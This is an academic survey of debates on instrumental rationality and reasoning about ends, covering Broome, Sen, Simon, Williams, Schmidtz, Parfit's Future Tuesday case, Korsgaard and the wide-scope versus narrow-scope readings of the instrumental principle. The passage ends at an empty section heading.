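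Philip Pettit made a related concession in 1991. According to Mamou, Pettit holds that people want outcomes for their properties. A man may want to see a film tonight but also not want to disappoint his mother, who hoped for his company. Decision theory starts from his attitude to the whole evening and does not explain how the evening's properties affect him. Pettit concludes that the theory has to rely on our everyday understanding of people's motives to determine which outcomes are the same.

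Mamou's own reply is that Broome asks too much of decision theory. When a theorist describes a choice between bets on the colour of a ball, she assumes that the description includes everything the gambler cares about. If he also finds red balls beautiful, she has left something out. Maurice can give her the description with three outcomes or the one with four, but he cannot claim that both are complete. He is irrational if the first is complete, but not if the second is. Decision theorists cannot use the axioms to find out which description is complete. A moderate Humean therefore neither permits nor forbids redescription, because her view concerns only what follows once the description is settled.

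An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows why the description of the options matters. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most people preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. Psychologists usually call this inconsistent, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. Mamou points out that this charge assumes people care only about how many live and die. That is true, but many of them would probably agree that they do, and would then have to admit their mistake. In such cases, requiring consistency still rules out some combinations of choices without judging anyone's goals.

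Changing the formal theory does not avoid the problem. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the value of staying at home is the average of its value if Maurice looks like a coward and its value if he does not, weighted by how likely each is. If those values are 0 and 10, and Maurice thinks he has a 40 per cent chance of looking like a coward, staying at home is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. But he can still insist that he was never considering staying at home in general, only staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

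These replies defend a smaller claim than the one moderate Humeans began with. If we know what a person cares about, including which differences matter to her, we can say whether her preferences are consistent without having to approve of what she cares about. But we first have to determine what she cares about, and Mamou admits that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at that stage. Someone who sincerely cared about every trivial difference would never be inconsistent, so a Humean could only call her very odd, whereas Broome would call her irrational.

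### The polite guest

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues more broadly that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Mamou gives a version of one of Sen's examples. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. Offered a big apple and an orange, you take the apple. Offered an orange and a small apple, you take the orange. Offered the two apples, you take the small one out of politeness. An observer who knew only your choices would conclude that you preferred a big apple to an orange, an orange to a small apple, and a small apple to a big one. He could not tell you apart from someone who ignored manners and had inconsistent preferences.

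Sen's conclusion is less damaging to Humeans than Broome's, because the external standard may be the guest's own wish not to seem greedy. An observer who learns of this wish can see that her choices fit together, even if he thinks her manners are silly. But Sen's argument counts against economists who hoped to study rationality through choices without asking about motives.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, answer Sen by adding the norm to the theory. Roughly, they ask whether a person's choice is the best, by some ranking, of the options the norm permits. Suppose a guest's norm is never to take the bigger of two apples. She can rank a big apple above an orange and an orange above a small apple, and still take the small apple when the only other fruit is the big one. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, also grants that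 we have to look at people's motives to tell whether their behaviour is inconsistent, but disputes what Sen concludes from this about the standard theory. Neither reply lets an observer infer the norm from the choices alone. If he could invent a new norm whenever a choice looked odd, every guest would count as consistent, just as every holidaymaker did when anyone could use Maurice's excuse.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

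Philosophers argued over which preferences are consistent, but the economist Herbert Simon was more interested in how people manage to choose. His *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" within the limits of the situation, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

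Simon's example of substantive rationality is finding the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. We can calculate the answer from the price and nutritional content of each food and the person's requirements for protein, vitamins and calories. The only fact about the chooser that matters is her goal. A relief worker who wants to feed as many refugees as possible from a fixed budget might need this diet, and so might the commandant of a labour camp who wants to spend as little as possible on keeping his prisoners alive. Both are substantively rational if they buy it.

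Horkheimer would have seen the commandant as an example of what goes wrong when reason only serves given ends. Simon's substantive rationality concerns only means, although Horkheimer's readers had come to use "substantive" for the judgement of ends. It also differs greatly from Mannheim's substantial rationality, because it requires no understanding. A shopper who happened to buy the cheapest adequate diet out of habit would be substantively rational without having thought about it. Simon's procedural rationality is closer to what Mannheim meant, since it depends on how a person thinks.

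Simon needed the second idea because people often cannot find the best means. A salesman who has to visit 20 towns and return home can choose from about 60 million billion routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need almost two years to try them all. Mathematicians have found cleverer methods that solve much larger cases exactly, but nobody knows one that works quickly for every case. Simon thought it pointless to prescribe the best route if finding it takes more work than anyone can do. A sensible salesman looks for a way to find a good route in the time he has.

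Simon reports that expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 possible continuations before making a move. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, examine a few promising moves and stop when they find one that is good enough, which Simon calls satisficing. He found that businessmen had similar needs. Economists who visited large firms after the war discovered that managers needed ways of estimating what a month's advertising or research would bring in, not advice to maximise profits.

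A procedure that usually works well can work badly in a particular situation. In one experiment that Simon describes, people had to predict a random series of two symbols, one of which appeared 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who always predicted the more common symbol would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Almost everyone looked for a pattern instead and predicted each symbol about as often as it appeared, so they were right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Looking for patterns is usually a good way to learn, so it is not obvious that these people deliberated badly until they had good reason to think there was no pattern.

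Simon also noticed that people revise some of their aims while they deliberate. A chess player who hoped to win a bishop may see that she cannot, and settle for a stronger position in the centre. Barros argues in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality* that "procedural rationality" sums up Simon's view of rational behaviour better than his more famous phrase, "bounded rationality", which he used mainly to criticise other theories. Neither of Simon's senses of rationality requires the player to ask whether winning at chess is worth her time.

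## Whether people can reason about final ends, 1961–2009

A chess player who asks whether winning is worth her time may be asking about means. If she plays for prize money, she can compare it with what she would earn by teaching. But if she simply loves to win, her question is about a final end, and instrumentalists hold that no reasoning could answer it. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, allows one exception, for cases where having one end affects how far we attain our others. An instrumentalist could tell the player to give up chess because tournaments are ruining a marriage she cares about more, but not because chess is only a game.

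From the 1960s onwards, several philosophers described ways of reasoning about ends that seemed to go beyond reasoning about means. Instrumentalists usually reply that all such reasoning is still about means. If a player can give a reason for wanting to win, they argue, she must be mentioning something else she wants, so winning was never her final end. This reply works better against some proposals than others.

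### Weighing ends and filling them in

The title of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's 1961–62 essay, *Deliberation Is of Ends*, contradicts Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means. Much everyday deliberation supports Kolnai's title. Suppose a man's mother keeps falling, and he wants her to be safe. She could be safe in a nursing home or in a room in his house. If safety were all that mattered, he could look up which arrangement leads to fewer falls. But the arrangements differ in other ways, so he also has to think about how much her independence, his marriage and his sleep matter.

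An instrumentalist can answer that the man already has all these ends and is looking for the arrangement that serves them best, as Weber's farmer did when he chose between his field and his daughter's schooling. But this answer assumes that the man's ends have definite weights before he starts to think. Decision theorists assume this too when they require him to compare any two options, and they do not tell him how to do so. If he has never had to weigh his mother's independence against his own sleep, his thinking may create the weights rather than discover them. That would be reasoning about ends, though only about the importance of ends he already has.

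In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle, the British philosopher David Wiggins (1980) thought that people often begin with an end too vague to have any means. He distinguished the means to an end from its constituents, the things that make it up. Someone who wants a good life or a satisfying career must first work out what would count as one. She can look for means only when she has a more definite description, and she may have to improve that description if the means prove too difficult.

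For example, a woman who leaves the army at forty wants a satisfying career, and a firm offers her a job running a warehouse. She has been assuming that satisfying work is work that uses her skills. This job would use them, but the thought of it bores her. When she asks why, she remembers that she most enjoyed watching recruits learn to do things they could not do a few months earlier. So she tries a better description of satisfying work, as work in which she teaches people something practical. Now she can look for means, such as a teaching certificate. If that would take three years and her savings would last for one, she can ask whether training apprentices at the warehouse would also fit the description.

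Perhaps her final end is a feeling of satisfaction, and teaching only produces it. Then she should be equally content with a pill that gave her the same feeling. If she would refuse the pill, she wants the teaching itself, and working this out has changed her aim.

David Schmidtz makes a better objection in *Choosing Ends* (2008). We can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to exercise, and about whether to wear a maroon tie without reconsidering the suit. So someone who chooses the constituents of an end has not yet assessed the end. The comparison is a little unfair to Wiggins, because everybody knows roughly what exercise is before choosing a form of it, whereas "a satisfying career" is so vague that the woman's description of it supplies most of the content. But Schmidtz is right that she never asked whether to want a satisfying career at all.

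### Petrol and tonic

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1980), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what is already in her "subjective motivational set". This set contains her loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction as well as her desires.

Williams's best-known example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. On the crudest version of Hume's view, his wish gives him a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams denies that the man has this reason, although his mistake would explain why he drank. If he knew what was in the bottle, his wish for gin would not lead him to drink from it. He can also have a reason without knowing it. If someone has hidden gin in a bottle marked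 "vinegar", he has a reason to open that bottle.

So far the man has corrected only his choice of means, but Williams thought deliberation included much else. People can arrange to satisfy several wishes in turn, decide which of two conflicting wishes matters more to them, or work out what would make an evening entertaining. Imagining something may also create a desire or destroy one. Suppose the man puts the petrol away and pictures the evening he had planned. His daughter left home that morning, and he is put off when he sees himself asleep in front of the television by nine. Then he imagines telephoning his brother, to whom he has not spoken for a year, and finds that he wants to.

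An instrumentalist may say that the man wanted company all along and has now found a means to it. Fehige's account of desire allows a subtler version of this reply. Roughly, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she pictured it fully and clearly. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still loves his children, because he would be pleased if he pictured them happy. Likewise, talking to his brother may have been dear to the man before he thought of it. This keeps the doctrine that reason only serves ends, but it makes the instrumentalist's advice to take a person's ends as given harder to follow than it sounds. If those ends include whatever would please him when he pictured it fully, he may have to think for a long time to learn what they are.

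Williams remained close to Hume in tying a person's reasons to that person's own concerns. He discusses Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family insists that he become a soldier like his ancestors. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams says that if no sound deliberation would lead Owen from his own concerns to the army, he has no reason to join, however much his family wishes he had one. They can call him selfish or a disgrace, but they would be wrong to say that he has overlooked a reason.

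How much Williams's condition excludes depends on what sound deliberation can do, and Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that the condition does not settle this. If Kant was right that reasoning alone can bring any rational person to care about duty, then everyone has an internal reason to do their duty, whatever they wanted beforehand. Williams doubted that reasoning had this power, but he needs a separate argument to support that doubt.

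### Ends that people choose in order to have ends

Schmidtz attempted a harder task than Williams did. He wanted to explain how someone can rationally choose a final end using only means-end reasoning. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and some years later she cares about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by acquiring other ends.

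Kate's surgery then seems to be a means to having a career. Schmidtz replies that people may choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. A student may set out to develop a love of writing because universities hire people who love to write. If he succeeds, he will go on writing after he retires, when no job depends on it. The difference appears when the original purpose goes away. If Kate operated only for prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about it. But she lost the aim of settling on a career as soon as she had settled on one, and that was when surgery began to matter to her. She may still value having a career without having to pursue one, just as a man always values his car but has to go after it only when the brake fails and it rolls down the hill.

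This is a good answer to the claim that surgery is not a final end for Kate. It does not address the claim that she reached that end by reasoning about means, and Schmidtz accepts that claim. He says he has shown how final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se".

Schmidtz still has to explain why Kate should want a career. He suggests that she wants something to live for, and that having it strengthens her will to survive. Survival lets her go on operating, so every end in this circle serves another and she no longer has to take any of them as given. She started from the instinct to survive, which Schmidtz compares to a launching pad because it is meant to be left behind. He admits that the argument cannot begin with someone who has no wish to live, unless some other desire, perhaps to be happy or to avoid boredom, takes its place.

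Many different careers could complete the circle, so Schmidtz compares them by how much they would give Kate to live for. Playing jazz guitar would give her less to live for than surgery does, because her friends find her playing intolerable and she wants to be good at what she does. A task can also be too easy, or so large that it overwhelms her. Schmidtz thinks we can question even the choice of a contented chess champion. Chess may satisfy him so completely because his devotion to it has withered his ability to care about anything else.

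The player who asked whether winning was worth her time could learn something from that case. But Schmidtz measures what an end does for the person who has it, and a gangster might do very well by this measure. The gangster's work is difficult, he is good at it, and his men depend on him. If he would find nothing else as absorbing, Schmidtz's comparison gives him no reason to stop, even though his victims have many reasons to want him to.

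### Making ends fit together

The American philosopher Henry Richardson (1994) argued that we can determine our ends rationally. Like Wiggins, he thought that people do this by making their ends more specific. The difficulty is that a person could fill in a vague end in whatever way suited him. Richardson had addressed this in his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, by arguing that a good specification fits the person's other ends.

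Suppose a critic wants to be a loyal friend and an honest reviewer, and a newspaper sends him a friend's dull novel to review. If loyalty means praising one's friends in public, he has to act against one of his ends. He asks himself what he values in loyalty and recalls that the friends he trusts most have told him when his own work was bad. He comes to think of loyalty as helping friends do well at what they care about. He declines the review and tells the novelist in private that the middle third should be cut. His new idea of loyalty is compatible with his honesty and better explains why he trusts the friends he does.

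The critic has changed his idea of what loyalty requires, though an instrumentalist may see only a compromise between two fixed ends. Someone who compromises loses a little of each thing he wanted, and would take the whole of both if he could. The critic does not regret the praise he left out, because he no longer thinks loyalty called for it. An instrumentalist could reply that coherence is the critic's real final end, and that he adjusted his idea of loyalty as a means to it. But the same argument would make avoiding contradictions the final end of a detective who drops a theory because it contradicts the evidence, and her decision does not show that she has such an end. Consistency is a standard for her reasoning, and coherence among ends may likewise be a standard for the critic's.

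Richardson therefore has the best claim to have described reasoning about ends that is not reasoning about means. He thought people could reason this way even about an ultimate end, meaning the one thing they want for its own sake and for the sake of which they want everything else. Some people doubt that anyone deliberates about an ultimate end outside philosophy, and Richardson answered them with worked examples. The critic might begin to do so by asking why friendship and honesty matter in his life.

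But he could also have made his ends fit together by giving up honesty. Whether that would be a worse solution depends on how many of his other ends require honesty. For most people many do, since they want others to believe them and would be ashamed to write what they know to be false. A man who wants only power has fewer ends to reconcile and may find it easy to make them coherent.

### A default theory and its gaps

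In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the American philosopher Robert Nozick described instrumental rationality as the default theory, meaning that everyone who discusses rationality can accept it, whatever else they believe. People who think that reason judges ends agree with Hume's followers that someone who wants to catch a train should not walk away from the station. (Whether the traveller must catch the train if he has no good reason to want to is a separate question.) But Nozick thought the theory was incomplete because it provides no way to assess goals.

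He suggested further conditions that rational preferences should meet. For example, a person should not have desires that she knows she cannot fulfil. She should also prefer to have whatever she needs to make choices at all, such as being alive, unless she has a particular reason not to. An instrumentalist could easily accept this second condition, since being alive is a means to most of the things people want. The first is harder to explain in terms of means. Someone who longs to have met Cleopatra may not give up anything else she wants as a result, and she cannot be choosing bad means, because there are none to choose from.

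These conditions require more than consistency. The man who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger would lose his life and all his later choices, so he fails the condition about choice unless he has a special reason. But a poisoner can meet both conditions, because his victim's death is possible and he will be alive to enjoy it. Nozick thought that nobody yet had an adequate theory of which goals are rational, and he did not claim to supply one.

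### Pain on a Tuesday

All these proposals begin with something that a person already wants or values. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) had argued earlier that some desires are irrational in themselves. He compared three theories of what a person has most reason to do. Under the Instrumental Theory, a person has most reason to fulfil his present desires. Under the Deliberative Theory, he has most reason to fulfil the desires he would have if he knew the facts and thought clearly. Under the Critical Theory, some desires give no reason for acting even then, and reason may require him to have others.

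| | A man wants fame for its own sake, but would not if he knew what it was like | A man who knows the facts would destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental Theory | He should seek fame | He should destroy the world |
| Deliberative Theory | He should not | He should destroy the world |
| Critical Theory | He should not | He should not, if the desire is irrational |

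Parfit argues that supporters of the Deliberative Theory cannot rely on the hope that no one who thought clearly would want to destroy the world. If "thinking clearly" means having no such desires, they have already decided which desires are irrational. If it does not, they are only predicting what people would want, and they must still account for anyone who thinks clearly and wants to destroy the world anyway.

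Parfit argues that our reason for acting is usually some feature of what we want and seldom the fact that we want it. Someone reads a book, for example, because it is witty. A desire can therefore be irrational if nothing about its object is worth wanting. Parfit applies this test sparingly. He thinks it cannot be irrational to love cold showers or hate the squeak of chalk, and he defends the wish that there should be parsley on the moon, an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. His clearest cases concern how people choose between pains.

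In the most famous of these cases, Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be worse, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this attitude is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

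Because this strange case may seem to prove little about real people, Parfit compares it with attitudes closer to common ones. Many people care less about pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines a man who gives full weight to pain in the next twelve months and half weight to all later pain. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time over two weeks in eleven months' time, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his house and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away. Both men care less about suffering because it falls beyond an arbitrary line.

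A follower of Hume can agree that the lines are arbitrary and still ask what mistake these men have made. The Tuesday man has no false beliefs, and his preferences need not be circular. Parfit claims that Tuesday is no reason for a preference, but the man treats it as one. Broome's rules for when two outcomes count as different rest on the same kind of judgement as Parfit's claim, so anyone who rejects it can resist both arguments.

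The American philosopher Sharon Street rejected it in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that what a person has reason to do depends on their own values, and that an eccentric whose values were perfectly coherent would not be making a mistake. She thinks Parfit's man seems irrational mainly because the story leaves out what he would be like. Richard Chappell sets out her two ways of completing the story in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

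In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. On Monday he might pay £50 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and early on Tuesday pay another £50 to move it back. His Monday self acts like someone who arranges for another person to suffer, which may be cruel without being irrational.

In the second version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street imagines that evolution has given him a weekly cycle, so that on Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Because the pain does not distress him, it is sensible for him to schedule his operations for that day. He no longer looks irrational, though he is very unlike us.

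Chappell objects that Indy no longer has the attitude Parfit described. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one morning that pain had stopped bothering him and conclude that it was Tuesday. His preferences may therefore depend on how the pain feels rather than the date. To test this, Chappell imagines a machine that will make Indy suffer either moderately on Wednesday or intensely on Tuesday, as he chooses. Before the Tuesday suffering, the machine will convince him that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. If Indy picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said if he picks Tuesday.

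The test is fair, and it shows that much of Indy's good sense came from his unusual Tuesdays. But Street could accept that a coherent man might choose the machine on Tuesday. She would agree that he will scream and beg for it to stop, but deny that this gives him a reason now to avoid it if nothing he values now would lead him, even after careful thought, to care about what he will feel then. Parfit would say that his future agony gives him a reason whether he cares about it or not.

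## Whether the demand to take the means stands on its own, 1997 to the present

Most philosophers accept Nozick's default theory, at least as a partial account of rationality, but Christine Korsgaard observed in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that they had not explained why people are required to take the means to their ends. She argued that this could not be the only requirement of practical reason.

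Suppose a man intends to kill an elderly colleague who vetoes every reform of their college. He believes that only arsenic will work, and that the only shop where he can get it closes for good at six this evening. At five he is still in his armchair. He still intends to kill the colleague, and nothing prevents him from going out.

The details matter because failing to pursue a means is often no mistake. If the poisoner thought that another poison would work, or that he could decide about the arsenic next week, he could stay in his chair without any fault in his planning. He also need not intend everything his plan will bring about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dentist knows that pulling a tooth will hurt. She doesn't have to intend the pain, since she will pull the tooth whether or not she intends to cause pain, but she does have to intend to use her instruments.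 The legal philosopher Joseph Raz noted that, given all these conditions, people may seldom have the chance to be incoherent in this way.

The poisoner has that chance and is taking it. Most philosophers think something is wrong with him besides his wish to kill, but they disagree about what that is and whether it means he ought to go to the shop.

### A rule that nobody could break

Korsgaard's argument starts from the premise that a rule can guide a person only if he could break it. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates this with the king in *The Little Prince*, who is never disobeyed but has no authority. The king checks an almanac to find out when the sun will set before he commands it to.

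On her reading, Hume identified a person's end with what he wants most, and judged what he wants most by what he actually does. In that case the poisoner who stays in his armchair must want to rest more than he wants the don dead, and sitting there is a means to resting. If he had gone to the shop instead, he would also have been taking the means to his end. Whatever he does counts as following the instrumental principle, so the principle cannot guide him.

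We can leave room for failure only if we separate the poisoner's ends from what he is in fact pursuing. Korsgaard considers two ways to do this. We could say that his ends are the things he has reason to want, but then we would be judging his ends, which instrumentalists think reason cannot do. Or we could say that his ends are what he "really wants", as opposed to what tempts him at five o'clock. But then he makes a mistake only if he ought to follow his real wants when he is tempted not to, and that principle is about which of his wants should govern him, not about means. Korsgaard concludes that both approaches go beyond instrumental rationality.

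On her own account, to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about by the means it requires. The poisoner has given himself a law and is now breaking it, which explains how he can fail. Korsgaard thinks he could not have given himself this law without regarding the murder as good in some way and believing he had a reason for it. She concludes that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone", in the words of the abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. Reason cannot require people to take the means to any end unless it also requires them to adopt certain ends.

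That conclusion does not yet follow. If the poisoner must believe that he has a reason to kill the don, he must accept some principle about ends, but that principle may be false. Korsgaard tries to close this gap by arguing that the value we find in our chosen ends depends on our power to give things value by choosing them, so anyone who values his ends must also value that power, wherever it occurs. If this is right, the poisoner's own choice commits him to respecting the don, and so to giving up the murder. Erkan's *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* reviews Andrea Sangiovanni's, Paul Guyer's and Rae Langton's criticisms of this view of choice.

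Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, rejects an earlier step, the claim that a person has to endorse what he chooses. Suppose the poisoner thinks that no reform is worth a life, but is so bitter about the latest veto that the wickedness of the murder attracts him. He can still choose to commit the murder and plan it with great skill. Wallace explains this by distinguishing thoughts that merely occur to us from those we accept. On the first warm day of term, a lecturer may find the idea of the beach appealing and go there, without accepting that its pleasures give him a reason to miss his class.

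Wallace agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is more than being moved by desires, and that people must be able to fail to do what they have chosen. But he argues that having a plan is enough to make such failure possible. If the poisoner plans to kill the don by Friday and does nothing, he has failed by the standard of his plan, whether or not he ever approved of it. This reply is convincing because it keeps Korsgaard's explanation of failure without her principle about ends, but it doesn't explain why the poisoner should carry out a plan he thinks wicked.

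Korsgaard has another argument that seems to need no such principle. Someone who always let timidity or idleness divert him would never really will anything. He would just act on one desire after another, and there would be no agent there to speak of. That may be true of a person who never follows through, but the poisoner may run his college's finances well and lapse only this once, and he would still be an agent after one evening in an armchair.

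Her conclusion is also conditional. A person who accepts that there can be no required means without required ends may decide that there are no requirements of either kind. *Practical Nihilism* presses this possibility, which is close to the position Millgram found in Hume's *Treatise*. Korsgaard thinks this view is not open to anyone who has to decide what to do.

### Hampton and the Tortoise

In a book published in 1998, Jean Hampton made a related argument against philosophers who accept instrumental requirements but find moral ones mysterious. These philosophers ask how a command could bind people regardless of what they want, and where it would fit in the world that science describes. Instrumental reason seems to avoid this difficulty because it involves only desires and causes, such as the poisoner's desire to kill the don and arsenic's power to do it.

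Hampton replied that the difficulty is the same in both cases. Neither his psychology nor chemistry establishes the further claim that he *ought* to buy the arsenic. That claim cannot depend on his wanting to obey the instrumental principle, because then he could escape the principle by not caring about it. So anyone who accepts the instrumental principle already accepts one requirement that doesn't depend on desire, and has no obvious ground for excluding others.

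One answer is that logical requirements also apply regardless of what someone wants. Someone who believes that a jar contains arsenic and that arsenic is poisonous ought to believe that the jar contains poison, whatever his desires. Few people find this mysterious or think that accepting it means accepting moral requirements too. The comparison makes the instrumental requirement seem more acceptable, but it grants Hampton's main point, since it replaces a requirement based on desire with one that is not.

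The poisoner cannot acquire the principle by making it one of his ends, either. Lewis Carroll described a similar problem in a dialogue published in 1895. A Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept another premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still refuses to draw the conclusion, and more premises of this kind will not help. Likewise, if the poisoner's trouble is that he doesn't take the means to his ends, giving him the new end of taking the means to his ends will not get him to act, because he won't take the means to that end either.

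James Dreier concluded in 2001 that instrumental rationality has a special status, because nobody could give reasons to a person who never connected means with ends. He also claimed that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. That doesn't follow, because a person could need instrumental rationality to respond to any reason even if some ultimate reasons are not instrumental.

Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, used Korsgaard's first condition against the instrumental principle. He argued that a genuine norm must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they can violate. According to the paper's abstract, no version of the principle meets both conditions. For example, if the poisoner merely likes the idea of the don's death, he can easily neglect the means, but it isn't reasonable to expect him to take them. If he fully intends the death, the expectation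 is reasonable, but then perhaps he cannot neglect the means, because sitting there until six would prove that he never intended it. The obvious counterexample is the guest who sits singing on the windowsill of the burning hotel. Finlay has to hold that the guest no longer intends to live, which is hard to believe if the guest is merely distracted.

### Ends without foundations

Hubin replies to Korsgaard that Humeans never had to identify a person's ends by his behaviour. A person's final ends are the things he values in themselves. Suppose the poisoner values the reform of the college in itself and is pursuing the murder only to bring it about. If the don's successor would be just as stubborn, the murder will not serve that end, and a Humean can tell the poisoner to pursue something else. A Humean can even criticise a final end indirectly, under the exception that Fehige allows, if the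 poisoner's devotion to reform is ruining everything else he cares about. But a Humean cannot call it irrational to want reform, or even murder, for its own sake. Hubin thinks that a critic who demands that Humeans be able to do so is assuming that they are wrong.

He admits that his view contains more than a principle about means. It also includes the claim that all reasons start from what a person values or desires, and he sets out the difficulty as three claims that do not sit comfortably together:

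- Practical reason recommends things only because they serve a person's ends.
- Ends can pass reasons on to means only if there are reasons for the ends.
- Nobody can judge final ends to be rational or irrational in themselves.

If all three are true, practical reason recommends nothing. Hubin rejects the second, using a model from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A parking regulation is legally valid because a council made it under powers granted by some more basic law. The chain of more basic laws ends in a rule that people in the society accept as the way to recognise what counts as law. Hart held that this last rule is neither valid nor invalid, and that asking whether it is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. Hubin likewise thinks that going to the shop is "rationally advisable" for the poisoner because it serves his final ends, which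 need not be advisable themselves.

Warren Quinn had wondered how a mere attitude could give someone a reason to act. He imagined a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but seems to have no reason to. Hubin answers that people can have an urge to do something without valuing it, as when they fall asleep in meetings.

Hubin admits that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons that they have in his sense. He could therefore tell the poisoner that the trip is advisable and still beg him not to make it. Hubin also concedes that Hart's comparison is imperfect, because people use "valid" in law almost entirely within a system of rules, whereas they use "reason" in many ways. A friend who tells the poisoner that he has no reason to buy arsenic is not misusing the word. Hubin answers that we sometimes want to assess an action from the standpoint of the person's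 own values, and that each of us has a special relationship to our own standpoint. This shows that his question is a real one, but the poisoner who wonders what to do is probably asking a different question.

### Where to put the "ought"

Many philosophers thought the trouble came partly from careless statements of the instrumental principle. Let *E* mean that the poisoner intends to kill the don, *B* that he believes he will kill him only if he now intends to buy arsenic, and *M* that he intends to buy it. Let *O* mean "he ought to make it the case that". The principle then has two readings.

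| Reading | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope** | (*E* ∧ *B*) → *O*(*M*) | If he has this end and this belief, he ought to intend to buy arsenic. |
| **Wide scope** | *O*((*E* ∧ *B*) → *M*) | He ought to be such that, if he has this end and this belief, he intends to buy arsenic. |

On the narrow reading, we only have to add that he does have the end and the belief:

*(E ∧ B) → O(M), and E ∧ B, therefore O(M)*

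So he ought to intend to buy the arsenic. On the wide reading this inference fails, because the "ought" covers the whole conditional. He can comply by intending to buy the arsenic, but also by giving up the murder. To reach *O*(*M*), we would need the extra premise that he ought to have the end and the belief:

*O((E ∧ B) → M), and O(E ∧ B), therefore O(M)*

That premise is false, since he ought not to intend the murder. The wide reading does allow an inference in the other direction:

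*O((E ∧ B) → M), and O(not M), therefore O(not (E ∧ B))*

If he ought not to intend to buy arsenic, he ought to give up either his goal of murder or his belief about the arsenic. The belief is well founded, so he ought to give up the goal.

The narrow reading has the worse consequence. On Sunday the poisoner has no thought of murder and no reason to buy arsenic. On Monday, for no good reason, he decides to kill the don. If the narrow "ought" is real, he now ought to intend to buy arsenic, and he has created a reason to do so merely by deciding to kill. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The narrow reading also makes Kant's two imperatives conflict. John Broome defended the wide reading in 1999, although Thomas Hill and Stephen Darwall had proposed versions of it earlier.

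The wide reading avoids bootstrapping as long as the poisoner can change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* covers the case in which he can give up neither his intention nor his belief. He can then comply with the requirement only by intending to buy the arsenic. If people ought to take every necessary means to what they ought to do, he ought to intend to buy it after all.

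Michael Bratman replied that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves. A man who is stuck with an end is not governing himself in that part of his life, so the reason does not apply there. John Brunero objected that the man may not know that he is stuck. He might think the matter over carefully and decide to buy the arsenic, and he would then seem very much to be governing himself.

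A better defence is to doubt the principle that someone who ought to do something always ought to do whatever is necessary for it. In a well-known example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which he can't do without accepting the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so it isn't clear that he ought to accept. The example is disputed, but the argument about the stuck poisoner fails without some version of that principle.

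Raz raised a different problem. He argued that if someone has a reason to do one thing or another, he has a reason to do each, since either would satisfy the original reason. The poisoner would then have some reason to intend to buy arsenic, because intending to buy it is one way of being coherent. Broome replied that a hungry man has a reason to stop his hunger, which either eating a sandwich or killing himself would do, yet he seems to have no reason at all to kill himself.

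The poisoner could also comply in a third way, by dropping his belief. He could persuade himself, with no new evidence, that a glass of sherry will kill the don just as well. On the wide reading, this is no worse than giving up the murder, although it is plainly less rational. Defenders of that reading can reply that he would be breaking a separate rule against believing things without evidence. That seems right, so the instrumental principle doesn't have to explain everything that is irrational about this.

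### Is there any reason to be coherent?

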